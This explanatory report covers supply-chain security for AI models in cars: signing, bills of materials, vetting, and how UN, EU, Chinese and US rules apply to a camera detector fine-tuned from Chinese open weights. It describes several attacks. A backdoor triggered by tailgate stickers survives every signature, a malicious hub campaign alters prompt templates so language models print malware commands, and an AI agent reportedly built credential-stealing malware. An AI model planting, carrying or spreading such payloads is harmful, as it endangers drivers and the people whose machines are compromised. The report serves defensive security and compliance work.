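# Supply-chain security for AI models in vehicles: bills of materials, component vetting and model signing

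## How an AI model reaches a vehicle and what can go wrong on the way

Supply-chain security for AI models in vehicles means recording where each part of a model came from, checking those parts, and making sure that the file running in the car is the one the engineers approved. Cars use AI models to detect pedestrians in camera images, read traffic signs and monitor the driver's attention. A company developing one usually starts with a pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained. It then trains the model further on its own data, converts the result with a chipmaker's tools and runs it on hardware from another firm. A mistake or an attack at any of these companies can affect the model running in the car.

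Much of the method for securing the AI supply chain comes from software engineers, who have dealt with other people's code for decades, but it fits models imperfectly. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can work out what a model will do by reading them, as a patient reviewer can with source code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) gives further reasons why the usual defences fall short: training is not deterministic, the behaviour of one component depends on others, and a model can be derived from several earlier models at once.

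### From the model hub to the car

In a hypothetical example with invented round figures, a carmaker (the company that builds and sells the vehicle and is accountable to regulators for it) wants a front camera that can detect cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It orders the camera and its software from a tier-1 supplier, a company that delivers complete systems directly to carmakers. The camera's object detector has 25 million parameters, called weights here, which take up 100 MB at 32 bits (four bytes) each.

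The supplier begins at a model hub, a website where people publish models for others to download. Hugging Face is the best known; *Sentry* (2025) also lists Kaggle, ModelScope and the ONNX Model Zoo. The publisher chose the training data and produced the weights, and the hub's operator runs the accounts and storage. The supplier controls only its choice of model and version. It mostly relies on the publisher's word for the model's provenance, the record of where the model came from and how it was produced. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 said that confirming a downloaded model comes from its claimed author is an open problem.

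The supplier then fine-tunes the model, training it further on road images from its own cameras. The carmaker's test fleet may collect these images and a contractor may label them, and the training code relies on open-source libraries that outside developers maintain. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so any signature from the publisher no longer matches the file, and someone has to sign the new version.

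The supplier then shrinks the model by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. In a simple scheme, each weight *w* becomes a whole number *q* between −128 and 127, and many weights share a scale *s*, so that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.2371 becomes 24, and the car computes with 0.24. At 8 bits per weight, the model shrinks from 100 MB to 25 MB, ignoring the few extra bytes for the scales. The quantized model behaves almost, but not exactly, like the original.

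After that, a compiler translates the model into instructions for the accelerator, a chip in the camera unit that specialises in neural-network arithmetic. The supplier runs the compiler, but the chipmaker typically wrote it, and few suppliers can inspect it. The output is the deployed model, the file that will run in the vehicle. Its bytes are completely different from those of the trained model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on language models, takes its title from this difference.

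Finally, the supplier combines the deployed model with the rest of the camera software and loads both onto an electronic control unit (ECU), one of the vehicle's computers. The carmaker fits the unit, tests the vehicle and decides whether to release it. It also runs the servers for over-the-air updates, which send new software or a new model to the vehicle by radio. In the example, 400,000 cars receive the same 25 MB file. The carmaker is responsible for all of them, but it may never have seen the training images or the uncompressed weights.

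Which party handles the model at each stage varies by project. Some carmakers train the model themselves and give it to the supplier to compile. The number of parties stays about the same. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that each party needs its own attestation (a signed statement about how something was made or what state it is in) so that it remains accountable for its contribution.

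### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits whatever the file's size, and flipping a single bit in the file gives a different result. Comparing hashes therefore reveals any change, provided the reference hash is trustworthy. An attacker who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the hash printed beside it. Hashes can also fail to match because of an honest mistake. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of attacks through pretrained models, examined a public model that matched neither of the two hashes its page had listed over time. The researchers guessed that the author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash, but a user who sees only the mismatch cannot tell such a mistake from tampering.

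A digital signature ties the hash to a key holder. The signer has a private key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. For a model file *M* with hash *H(M)*, the signer computes

σ = Sign(*sk*, *H(M)*)

and sends σ along with the file. Whoever receives a file *M′* runs Verify(*pk*, *H(M′)*, σ), which in practice succeeds only if *M′* is identical to *M* and the signature came from the holder of *sk*. The recipient learns who signed and that nothing has changed since.

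An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other. An AIBOM extends the list to models, datasets and training. Neither list changes the product, but when somebody announces a flaw in a component, the carmaker can look up whether it has that component and where.

### Four failures

*Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, a 2025 position paper by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the most useful overview of the dangers. It applies the standard picture of attacks on open-source software to models: training code corresponds to source code, training data to a dependency, training to the build, and the finished model to the package. An attacker can interfere at any of these points, compromise the model hub, or persuade someone to use a bad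 model. Researchers had already studied poisoned training data at length, and the paper's contribution is to show how much else is exposed.

Some of its cases are real attacks: malware on Hugging Face (over a hundred instances by one count), accounts that imitated well-known organisations, and compromises of the PyTorch framework through its dependencies. The paper also cites reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run. Other cases are weaknesses that researchers found before any known attacker used them, such as 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, some of which would have let a thief upload models under someone else's name. None of these cases involved a vehicle programme. For the camera detector, the dangers are four kinds of failure that need different defences.

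An attacker can replace or alter a model at the publisher's account, on the hub, on the supplier's server or on the way to the car. The hub is an obvious target. Hugging Face confirmed in July 2026 that an attack powered by an AI agent had hit it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*), though a breach does not by itself mean that anybody altered a model. Publishers can also change their own files after people have begun to trust them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign first added a Windows remote-access program to the end of language-model files. It later altered the template that wraps each prompt, so that the model would print the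 command to unpack the program. An object detector has no such template, but any file on a hub can change after it is reviewed, so a review in March is no evidence about the file there in June.

**Some model formats and loading options let a downloaded model run code** on the machine that loads it. On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog found a credential stealer disguised as a language model on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the configuration file pointed the loader to the attacker's code, which ran before the loader had read any weights if the user had allowed remote code. Hugging Face disabled the repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victim. In the camera example, such an attack would first compromise a workstation at the supplier rather than a car. That workstation may hold the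 training data and perhaps a signing key, and with a stolen key the attacker can replace the model and sign the replacement.

**Backdoored weights.** A backdoor is hidden behaviour, trained or edited into a model, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model file is intact and contains no malicious program. A backdoored model can pass ordinary validation because the validation images do not contain the trigger. *BadNets* made the danger widely known in 2017 and recommended obtaining pretrained models from trusted sources and having repositories require signatures. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes backdoors in third-party models as hard to find and harder to remove. That paper is about models that write code, but the difficulty it describes, that nobody can check weights entry by entry, also applies to detectors.

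**A vulnerable library around the model.** Even if the weights are sound, the software that trains, converts or runs them may be vulnerable. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) lists several incidents, including one in 2022 in which attackers compromised a dependency of PyTorch and could steal SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to other machines. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) describes innocuous-looking code that enters through a dependency and targets the model itself. Often the library just contains a bug, such as one in an image decoder, that an attacker could exploit later. News of a flaw also doesn't spread reliably. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced models with known security problems into fine-tuned descendants and finished applications, but only by joining several unconnected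 sources of data.

### Which control catches which failure

Four controls come up repeatedly in the rest of the subject: the bill of materials, the signature, vetting (inspecting files and libraries before use) and behavioural tests (running the model on chosen inputs and examining the outputs).

| Failure | Bill of materials | Vetting | Behavioural tests | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File replaced or altered | Only if it holds a trusted hash and someone compares it | Sometimes | Only if the change shows in the outputs | Yes, for changes after signing |
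| File runs code when opened | No | Often | No; the code may run before the test starts | No, if the signer signed the hostile file |
| Weights carry a backdoor | No, though it may reveal a doubtful origin | No | Sometimes, if the tests come near the trigger | No |
| Vulnerable library | Yes, for known flaws in listed parts | Yes, for known flaws | Rarely | No |

The controls in the table are weakest against backdoors. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* likewise calls bills of materials and static code analysis ill-suited to finding them. People most often get the entry under "Signature" wrong.

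Suppose the publisher of the pretrained detector trained it to overlook any vehicle with a certain pattern of stickers on its tailgate, and then signed the file. The supplier verifies the signature and fine-tunes the model. If the backdoor survives, the accuracy figures still look normal because none of the supplier's validation images shows the pattern. The supplier quantizes and compiles the model and signs the output. The carmaker signs the update, and 400,000 ECUs verify the file and load it, so the backdoor reaches the vehicles even though every check gave the correct result. Stronger cryptography would not have helped, because the model enters the formula above only through *H(M)*, and what it computes from an image plays no part. The signatures also protect the backdoor in transit, since changing the compiled weights to disable it would make verification fail.

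Signing is still worth doing because it rules out tampering between the signer and the car. Once somebody discovers the backdoor, the signed records also help to establish where it came in and which cars have it. Meiklejohn and colleagues present signing as a first step that gives "a basic notion of integrity". They also answer the objections that it is premature while the tools keep changing and that it takes too much computing time. On a 128-processor server, they hashed and signed a 14 GB language model in 1.36 seconds. A 2,276 GB model took about 32 minutes, nearly all of it for hashing. The camera's 25 MB file is more than 500 times smaller than the 14 GB model, but an ECU is much slower than their server, so these figures do not predict start-up time in a car. Computing time is a poor explanation for how few publishers sign. The paper cites studies that found Hugging Face's own signing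 feature in use on fewer than 2% of models.

### Has it happened to a car?

No publicly documented attack appears to have reached a production vehicle through its AI model. The firmest evidence is the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It stated in January 2026 that "no attacks directly targeting the onboard AI systems have been recorded". No later case has turned up, but the evidence for the months since is thinner.

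This offers limited reassurance, because the same assessment warns that such an attack would be difficult to prove or attribute in such complex systems. If the stickered tailgate caused a crash, investigators would see that the detector had missed a vehicle, which sometimes happens without an attack. Upstream Security counted 494 automotive cyber incidents in 2025 and warned of new risks from AI, according to Techtime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026), but that total covers the whole sector and does not measure attacks on models.

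Researchers have fooled driver-assistance systems from outside the car. In 2020, a team hid phantom road signs in a digital billboard advertisement and made a carmaker's autopilot stop in the middle of a road. Attacks like this show the camera a misleading scene without changing the model file, so supply-chain controls do not address them.

The EU assessment nonetheless ranks a supply-chain attack among the most serious risks. Of the 107 risks identified, 14 reached the top group, which required a critical impact and at least a medium likelihood. In one of the 14, a hostile state changes an automated driving system during training so that it misreads the road in specific situations abroad. The NIS Cooperation Group also considers a supplier that, under government pressure, delivers the change in a normal over-the-air update. Such an update could carry the supplier's genuine signature.

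## Establish which rules apply and what they require you to show

The United States bans some vehicle software based on who controls the company that supplies it, to guard against suppliers that act under government pressure. Regulators elsewhere mostly want evidence that the carmaker manages its suppliers and protects its updates. Hardly any binding rules mention AI models, so carmakers have to work out how general wording about software and suppliers applies to a file of model weights.

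### UN regulations and the standards behind them

In countries that apply UN Regulations 155 and 156, carmakers must comply with them to get type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle type. The EU has required both for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States has not joined the agreement behind the regulations, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity. An approval authority audits the carmaker's cybersecurity management system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the carmaker also submits a risk assessment, the protective measures it chose and its test results. The carmaker has to show how it manages its dependence on contracted suppliers and service providers, and the authority checks that the carmaker has collected and verified the necessary information through the supply chain.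 The regulation places no duty on the tier-1 supplier, so the carmaker must secure this evidence by contract.

That works badly for the camera's pretrained detector, whose publisher has no contract with anyone in the supply chain and does not have to answer questions. The carmaker still has to manage the risk, but the regulation's annex of threats does not list backdoored weights, although it does list manipulated updates and compromised signing keys.

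Regulation 156 covers software updates. The carmaker must be able to identify every software version in a type-approved system, along with data for checking its integrity (in practice, usually hashes). Before each update, it must assess whether the change affects anything the authority approved, and it must protect the update against tampering. The regulation defines software to include digital data as well as instructions, so it covers model weights even though it doesn't mention AI. A retrained detector for the 400,000 cars therefore needs the same assessment as new code. If the detector changes how an approved emergency braking system behaves, the carmaker may need to extend the approval before releasing the update.

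Neither regulation prescribes an engineering method. Most carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. It is voluntary, but carmakers write it into supplier contracts and offer the resulting documents as evidence under Regulation 155. A company following it analyses threats, evaluates each supplier's capability and agrees in writing who does each security task. The standard has no provisions specific to AI models.

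ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It calls for documented safety requirements, controlled datasets, tests, monitoring after release and a reasoned argument that the AI system is safe enough. It mainly addresses models that fail by accident, for instance because the training images contained too few cyclists at night, and leaves deliberate attacks largely to the cybersecurity standards. A supplier that starts from somebody else's weights will struggle to meet the specification in full, because it can document its own road images but not the data used to train the original model.

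The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published its current cybersecurity best practices in 2022. They are voluntary, although the agency can order a recall if a weakness amounts to a safety defect. The practices recommend keeping a database of the hardware and software components in each electronic control unit and each vehicle, detailed enough to find the affected cars when somebody reports a flaw. They mention machine learning only as something an attacker might fool through the sensors.

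### Europe's general laws mostly stop at the vehicle

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not require the supplier to keep an SBOM for the camera unit, because it excludes products that fall under the EU's general vehicle safety regulation, which covers type-approved vehicles and the systems and components designed for them. For digital products that the Act does cover, manufacturers must draw up an SBOM that lists at least the top-level dependencies, and the main requirements apply from December 2027. These products may include general-purpose software that the supplier buys for its workstations, in which case the supplier can expect an SBOM to exist for that software.

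Under the AI Act, AI that serves as a safety component in a type-approved vehicle can count as high-risk, but the Act's detailed duties on data governance, technical documentation and cybersecurity do not apply to it directly. The European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so a carmaker should expect them to appear eventually in vehicle legislation. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package that amended the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but the delay matters little for the camera because the Act never applied them directly to vehicles.

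### China and the UN's draft on automated driving

China has mandatory national standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495-2024) and software updates (GB 44496-2024), which began to apply to newly approved vehicle types in January 2026. They are structured like the UN regulations but prescribe more of the technical tests, and neither standard covers where a model came from.

Another Chinese standard will require carmakers to build continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management into new cars with driver assistance systems, according to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026). A carmaker selling the same car in China and the United States may therefore need two versions of its connectivity software, one that meets Chinese requirements for remote management and one that uses no Chinese suppliers, with separate records for each.

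In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. The draft centres on an audited safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and reports from vehicles in service. This evidence concerns how the whole driving system behaves more than where its parts come from. Even after adoption, a UN regulation is binding only in countries that apply it, so a carmaker has to check its status in each market.

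### The US connected-vehicle rule

The rule in subpart D of 15 CFR part 791 is about origin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) contains the rule as the Commerce Department issued it, with a long preamble explaining the reasons for it. The bureau argues that Chinese and Russian law can compel companies to cooperate with the security services, which could then extract data from American cars or manipulate them remotely.

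eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the online text of the regulation, defines two kinds of system. A vehicle connectivity system communicates by radio above 450 MHz. An automated driving system can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, which the bureau equates with Level 3 and above on the industry's scale. Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while the driver supervises, fall below that line. The rule applies to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) and contains three bans:

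- From model year 2027, carmakers may not knowingly import or sell vehicles whose connectivity or automated-driving software has a Chinese or Russian link.
- From the same model year, carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell vehicles containing connectivity hardware or covered software, wherever it came from.
- From model year 2030, importers may not bring in connectivity hardware with a Chinese or Russian link. For parts without a model year, the date is 1 January 2029.

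The link exists if the software was designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by a person "owned by, controlled by, or subject ..." either country. Such persons include any company headquartered or incorporated in China, even if it is the wholly owned subsidiary of an American company. They also include any company elsewhere that Chinese interests control through a majority of votes, a dominant minority, board seats or contracts. An employee's nationality alone does not create the link.

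The rule binds US companies that make or import connected vehicles or add automated driving to them, as well as importers of connectivity hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Small Entity Compliance Guide for the Connected Vehicles Final Rule* confirms that small businesses get no general exception. A foreign tier-1 supplier has no filing duty, but its American customer will need its records. "Knowingly" also covers awareness that something is highly probable and wilful avoidance of the facts, so a carmaker cannot protect itself by declining to ask where a model came from.

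#### What the carmaker has to declare

A carmaker whose vehicles contain covered software must file a Declaration of Conformity at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. If nothing material has changed, it may instead confirm the earlier declaration for the new model year. An authorised officer or employee certifies, under penalty for false statements, that the software has no prohibited link and that the company has done due diligence.

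The bureau originally proposed that companies file a bill of materials with each declaration, but it dropped that requirement in the final rule. The carmaker, or a third party acting for it, must still keep documentation, "either through an SBOM or otherwise", and produce it on request. For every proprietary addition to the software, the documentation must identify at least the author, timestamp, component name and supplier. These fields do not cover a model's training data or parent model, although the G7 agencies' voluntary guidance on an SBOM for AI does.

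Due diligence also has to cover people who don't write code. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Releases More FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*, a law firm's summary of official answers from July 2025, reports that assembly, packing and testing may count as development, manufacture or supply. If a contractor in China loads the deployed model onto the ECUs, the carmaker should check that step even if no Chinese engineer worked on the weights.

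A carmaker needs a new declaration if it discovers an error or omission that could mislead the bureau about the software's source, but a software update does not by itself require one. An over-the-air update that replaces the detector with one of different origin could easily reveal such an error, so the origin check belongs in the release process for every new model.

#### The three exclusions

The definition of covered software excludes firmware, which the rule describes as software whose primary purpose is to control, configure and communicate directly with a particular hardware device. The bureau excluded it because banning firmware would have effectively banned the hardware it ships with. A detector probably does not qualify as firmware, since its purpose is to interpret the road rather than operate the chip.

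Open-source software is also excluded if its human-readable source code is available "in its entirety" to use, study, modify and redistribute. The exclusion ends if someone modifies the software for proprietary purposes and does not share the result.

The exclusion for older software covers subcomponents designed, developed, manufactured or supplied before 17 March 2026. It ends if an entity under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction maintains or alters them after that date. The bureau added it because carmakers said they could not trace every contributor to code that had grown over many years. Venable's *BIS Connected Vehicle Rule Requires Vehicle Software to be Disconnected from China* (2026), a law firm's guide published shortly before the deadline, advised companies to complete any transfer of code or rights by that day and to keep evidence that no Chinese or Russian party could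 still access or change the code.

### A driving model fine-tuned from Chinese open weights

Suppose the tier-1 supplier is German and built the detector from a Chinese laboratory's open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The laboratory also published the code for running the model, but not its training data. The supplier fine-tuned the model on its own road images and keeps the new weights secret. The carmaker wants to sell the car in the United States for model year 2027.

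If the camera serves only a Level 2 driver-assistance system, the software ban does not cover the detector. The car has no automated driving system as the rule defines it, and the definition of connectivity systems excludes equipment used only for sensing, including video. A Chinese-derived model is therefore lawful there under this rule, regardless of the quality of its weights.

The same detector in a Level 3 system may be covered, depending on which processor runs it. Covered software must run on the "primary processing unit or units" of an item that directly enables automated driving. The bureau describes such a unit as the central or graphics computing unit that runs the applications and the operating system. A detector on the car's central computer would very probably qualify, but one on a small accelerator inside the camera might not. The bureau has said that software on ancillary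 processors may not be covered, depending on the architecture.

There must also be a foreign interest in the software. The bureau interprets this to include intellectual property in the product and licence agreements for its use. The laboratory's retained copyright in the published model would probably qualify, and the German supplier's rights in the finished detector almost certainly would.

**The open-source exclusion almost certainly does not cover this model's weights.** The regulation refers only to source code, and weights are not human-readable source code in any ordinary sense. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it added the words "in its entirety" because of developments in AI. In its view, neural networks that "bill themselves" as open source but withhold source code or training data do not meet the usual definition. The Chinese laboratory withheld its training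 data, and a permissive licence on the weights does not make up for that.

The preamble is the agency's explanation and not part of the regulation, so a carmaker could argue that the operative text never mentions training data. That argument is a weak basis for a declaration signed under penalty, because the same text would still require "source code" for a set of learned numbers, and the only source code is the code that runs the model. The preamble does seem to allow for a model whose developer publishes the code and all the training data, though the bureau has not said that such a model's weights would qualify.

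**Would the exclusion survive fine-tuning?** This matters only if the parent model qualified in the first place. On a plain reading of the regulation, secret fine-tuned weights are a proprietary modification that has not been shared, so the exclusion no longer applies. The preamble is more lenient. There the bureau calls the final clause "redundant" and says it is aimed at changes outside the limits of the open-source licence. It does not count "permissible customization within the terms of the open-source license" as modification. Many open licences allow private fine-tuning, so a supplier could claim that its training was customisation, though neither passage mentions fine-tuning. Publishing the fine-tuned weights would strengthen the claim, but few suppliers would want to give their detector away.

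The official guidance offers little help on model weights. The answer on covered software in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles* repeats the definition and does not mention them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*, which covers the April 2025 answers, does not mention them either, and neither does the firm's account of the July 2025 answers.

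The bureau's approach to ordinary code suggests that, without the open-source exclusion, the detector would still count as Chinese, even if the supplier argued that fine-tuning had made it a German product by changing the weights. The bureau refused to set a minimum share below which Chinese code would not count, partly because companies could dilute that share by adding more code. Under the rule, one Chinese subcomponent makes the whole automated-driving suite Chinese. It is unsettled whether a parent model is a "subcomponent" of the model trained from it, but a carmaker that assumes it is not takes a considerable risk.

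The project may still comply if the supplier downloaded the weights before 17 March 2026 and no Chinese entity has altered its copy since, because the parent model then plausibly counts as older software. On that reading, the German supplier's own fine-tuning is not a problem, because the condition concerns only later work by entities tied to a foreign adversary. Merging the laboratory's improved weights from September 2026 would break the condition. To show that it qualifies, the supplier needs a dated log of the download, the file's hash and the licence as it stood that day.

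Even this route is uncertain. ArentFox Schiff reports an official answer from April 2025 that older software is covered if a foreign person *supplies* it after the deadline, regardless of when it was written. A download in June 2026 would probably be covered under that answer. Read literally, the answer could also cover the German supplier's delivery of the finished detector to the American importer, because a German company is a foreign person too. Venable's later guide treats continued involvement by a foreign-adversary entity as decisive, which would exclude that delivery. The regulation supports Venable's reading more than the literal one, but it does not resolve the question for weights.

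The carmaker can ask the bureau for an advisory opinion on the actual transaction. The bureau has set itself 60 days to reply. Only connected-vehicle manufacturers and hardware importers can request an opinion, so the supplier cannot. Alternatively, the carmaker can apply for a specific authorisation, describing the software, the security standards behind it and how it would limit Chinese influence. The bureau will consider compliance with ISO/SAE 21434, Regulation 155 and NHTSA's best practices, but it has refused to treat ISO/SAE 21434 as sufficient on its own.

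A security engineer may find the result odd. A file downloaded once and then kept offline gives the Chinese laboratory no remote access to the car, and remote access is the bureau's main worry. The file could still contain a backdoor from its original training, but so could an American model, which this rule would allow without any test of its behaviour.

### Where the US rule stands in December 2026

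The software ban has begun to affect cars already in production. In June, AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reported that Ford had asked the Commerce Department for permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus. Ford says it develops the car's software in the United States and installs it in China, according to a Reuters report relayed in Ma's *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (2026). Imports of the 2027 model were likely to begin in January. Bea's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (2026) still described the request as pending on 1 December. The bureau does not publish its decisions on specific authorisations, so the outcome may never appear in an official list.

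Companies can announce their own authorisations. Volvo Cars, which the Chinese group Geely controls, said in May that it had obtained one, according to IT之家's *美国限制车辆搭载中国软件后，福特等车企争相申请豁免* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the same Reuters story. Volvo's cars still have to meet the rule's other requirements. The story also reports that General Motors has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027.

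The bureau opened another route in June 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations* describes an Approved Supplier Registry, to which suppliers can apply directly. Once the registry lists both a supplier and its product, carmakers can use that product without a specific authorisation of their own, though they must still file declarations and watch for changes. The bureau can remove an entry at any time on national-security grounds. If the bureau is willing to list a model derived from a Chinese one, the registry may be more practical for the German supplier than having every American customer apply separately.

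Congress may tighten the ownership test. In July, Yu (2026) reported in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* on proposed legislation with thresholds for Chinese ownership, which could affect carmakers based outside China. The present rule is based on control and has no fixed percentage. A threshold would be easier to apply, but it could cover a supplier whose Chinese shareholders have no say in its software.

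The "new BIS rules" reported in late 2026 do not amend the connected-vehicle rule. They refer to an interim final rule that the bureau issued on 16 November. Gasgoo's *Horizon Robotics' Yu Kai Responds to BIS New Rules* (2026) says that it tightens *export* controls on advanced chips, including remote computing in overseas data centres, chip manufacture, packaging and testing. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of driving chips whose head responded to the rule on 1 December, said that some of its chips were still awaiting approval from the bureau and that it expected clearance within one to three months. A carmaker using those chips might face a shortage, and if it changed chips it would have to compile the detector again, then assess and sign the new deployed model.

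### Evidence by rule

| Rule | Whom it binds | Evidence required | Explicit mention of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Carmakers seeking type approval where it applies | Audited management system, risk assessment, supplier risks, test results | No |
| UN Regulation 156 | Carmakers seeking type approval where it applies | Software versions, integrity data, assessment and protection of updates | No, but "software" includes data |
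| ISO/SAE 21434 | Nobody by law; often suppliers by contract | Threat analysis, supplier evaluation, written division of tasks | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Nobody by law | Dataset records, tests and a safety argument for the AI | Yes |
| NHTSA best practices | Nobody by law | Recommended inventory of components and versions | Machine learning only, as a target of sensor attacks |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, excluding type-approved vehicles and their parts | SBOM and vulnerability handling for products it covers | No specific duty for vehicle models |
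| EU AI Act | Developers and users of AI, with no direct high-risk duties for type-approved vehicles | None directly for the camera; future vehicle rules may add some | Yes, but not for the camera directly |
| Chinese cybersecurity and update standards | Carmakers selling in China | Management systems and prescribed technical tests | No |
| Chinese driver-assistance standard | Makers of new vehicles with these systems | Safety monitoring, data recording and remote management | No reported duty on a model's origin |
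| UN draft on automated driving | Nobody until adopted and applied | Safety management audit, safety case and in-service reports | Concerned mainly with the whole system |
| US connected-vehicle rule | US carmakers, importers and integrators of automated driving | Declaration, due diligence, records of authors and suppliers | Not in the regulation; the preamble discusses neural networks |

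## List the model's components in a bill of materials

A bill of materials can provide much of the evidence these rules call for, such as software versions, hashes, suppliers and authors. Security agencies have published a baseline for ordinary software and separate guidance for AI, and two file formats can hold the information described in both. None of this is specific to vehicles. A supplier that follows only the baseline for ordinary software can deliver a list for the camera that looks complete but omits the detector.

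### The baseline for ordinary software

The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with 17 partner agencies on 29 July 2026 to replace a US list from 2021. It raises the number of data fields from seven to 17 but adds no legal requirement (TechInformed, *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*). A carmaker that wants the new fields has to ask for them in its supplier contracts.

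Nine of the fields describe the list itself, including who wrote it, when, with which tool and in which format. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm. The hash is new and lets the carmaker check that a library in the camera unit is the one on the list. The list's author now also adds a digital signature, but a signed list can still be wrong or incomplete, and CISA's document doesn't cover how to check for that.

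The 2021 baseline covered only top-level dependencies. CISA now asks for transitive dependencies too, meaning the components that other components depend on. Suppose the camera's runtime library, which loads the detector and runs it on the accelerator, uses an image decoder that uses a compression library. The compression library now belongs on the list. If the camera contains two versions of it, each gets its own entry. When somebody reports a flaw in a component that isn't on the list, the carmaker should be able to conclude that the camera is not affected.

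If a supplier leaves a field empty, CISA asks it to say whether it doesn't know the information or is withholding it, a distinction the 2021 version did not make. The supplier should also give recipients a way to ask about redacted security information. If the supplier withholds essential data, a recipient may treat the list as incomplete.

The baseline applies to AI software, but CISA added no AI-specific fields, and several definitions fit a model badly. An SBOM "may exclude non-code files", so it could leave out the trained detector, which is 100 MB of numbers. The component hash covers an "executable component artifact", which on an ordinary reading does not include weights. A dependency is a component "necessary for the operation" of another, which leaves out the pretrained model the supplier started from, because the camera runs without it.

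The case for listing the deployed model is stronger, because the compiler's output includes instructions for the accelerator. A supplier could still list the operating system, the runtime library and every decoder, omit the detector on the grounds that it is a data file, and argue that the list meets the baseline. A contract clause stating that model files count as components would rule out that argument.

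### What the G7 guidance adds

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published guidance in May 2026 on the "SBOM for AI", its term for an AIBOM. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries wrote the guidance with the European Commission. It lists 50 elements, in seven clusters, that supplement the ordinary SBOM fields.

| Cluster | Elements | Example for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the list, and at what stage |
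| System-level properties | 9 | How images pass from the sensor to the detector and on to the braking software |
| Models | 13 | Hash, version, parent model and training method of the detector |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, labelling and licence of the road images |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Runtime library; link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures; where to look up known vulnerabilities |
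| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness to manipulation; response time |

The model hash is probably the most valuable element for a driving model. Its definition repeats the baseline's wording about an executable artifact, but its example is the hash of "the weights or model file", so weights belong in the record.

The guidance also covers lineage, the earlier models from which a model is derived. The G7 agencies ask for the predecessor in the model's description, and they widen the dependency relationship to include a component "largely derived from" another. A supplier should record the predecessor in both places. If a researcher finds a backdoor in the pretrained detector, the carmaker's software can follow structured links to the models derived from it, but it may miss a model whose predecessor is named only in a paragraph of text.

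The G7 guidance allows a model to have several producers, so the list can name both the companies that pretrained it and those that fine-tuned it. CISA wants a single producer for each component. The supplier can satisfy both by listing the pretrained and fine-tuned detectors as separate entries, each with its own producer. Separate entries also suit the US connected-vehicle rule, under which one Chinese contributor can determine whether the model is allowed.

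The elements for a model's inputs and outputs can record the image size, colour channel order and range of pixel values that a camera's detector expects. If a software update swaps the red and blue channels, the detector may perform badly even though its hash is still correct.

Some examples in the guidance, such as tokenizers and context length, concern language models, and the camera's record can list them as not applicable. None of the 50 elements is specifically for quantization, the calibration set or the compiler. The calibration set is a small collection of images that the supplier runs through the trained model during quantization to choose scales for the values computed between its layers. It can go into the record as another dataset, and the compiler can go under infrastructure software. The dataset entry should specify the kind of calibration, because vehicle engineers also use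 the word for aligning a camera or setting an ECU's parameters.

The G7 agencies considered an element for how much autonomy a system has but left it out, partly because safety requirements may cover it. A carmaker selling in the United States still needs to know whether the detector serves a Level 2 or a Level 3 system, and can reasonably record this in the element for the intended application area.

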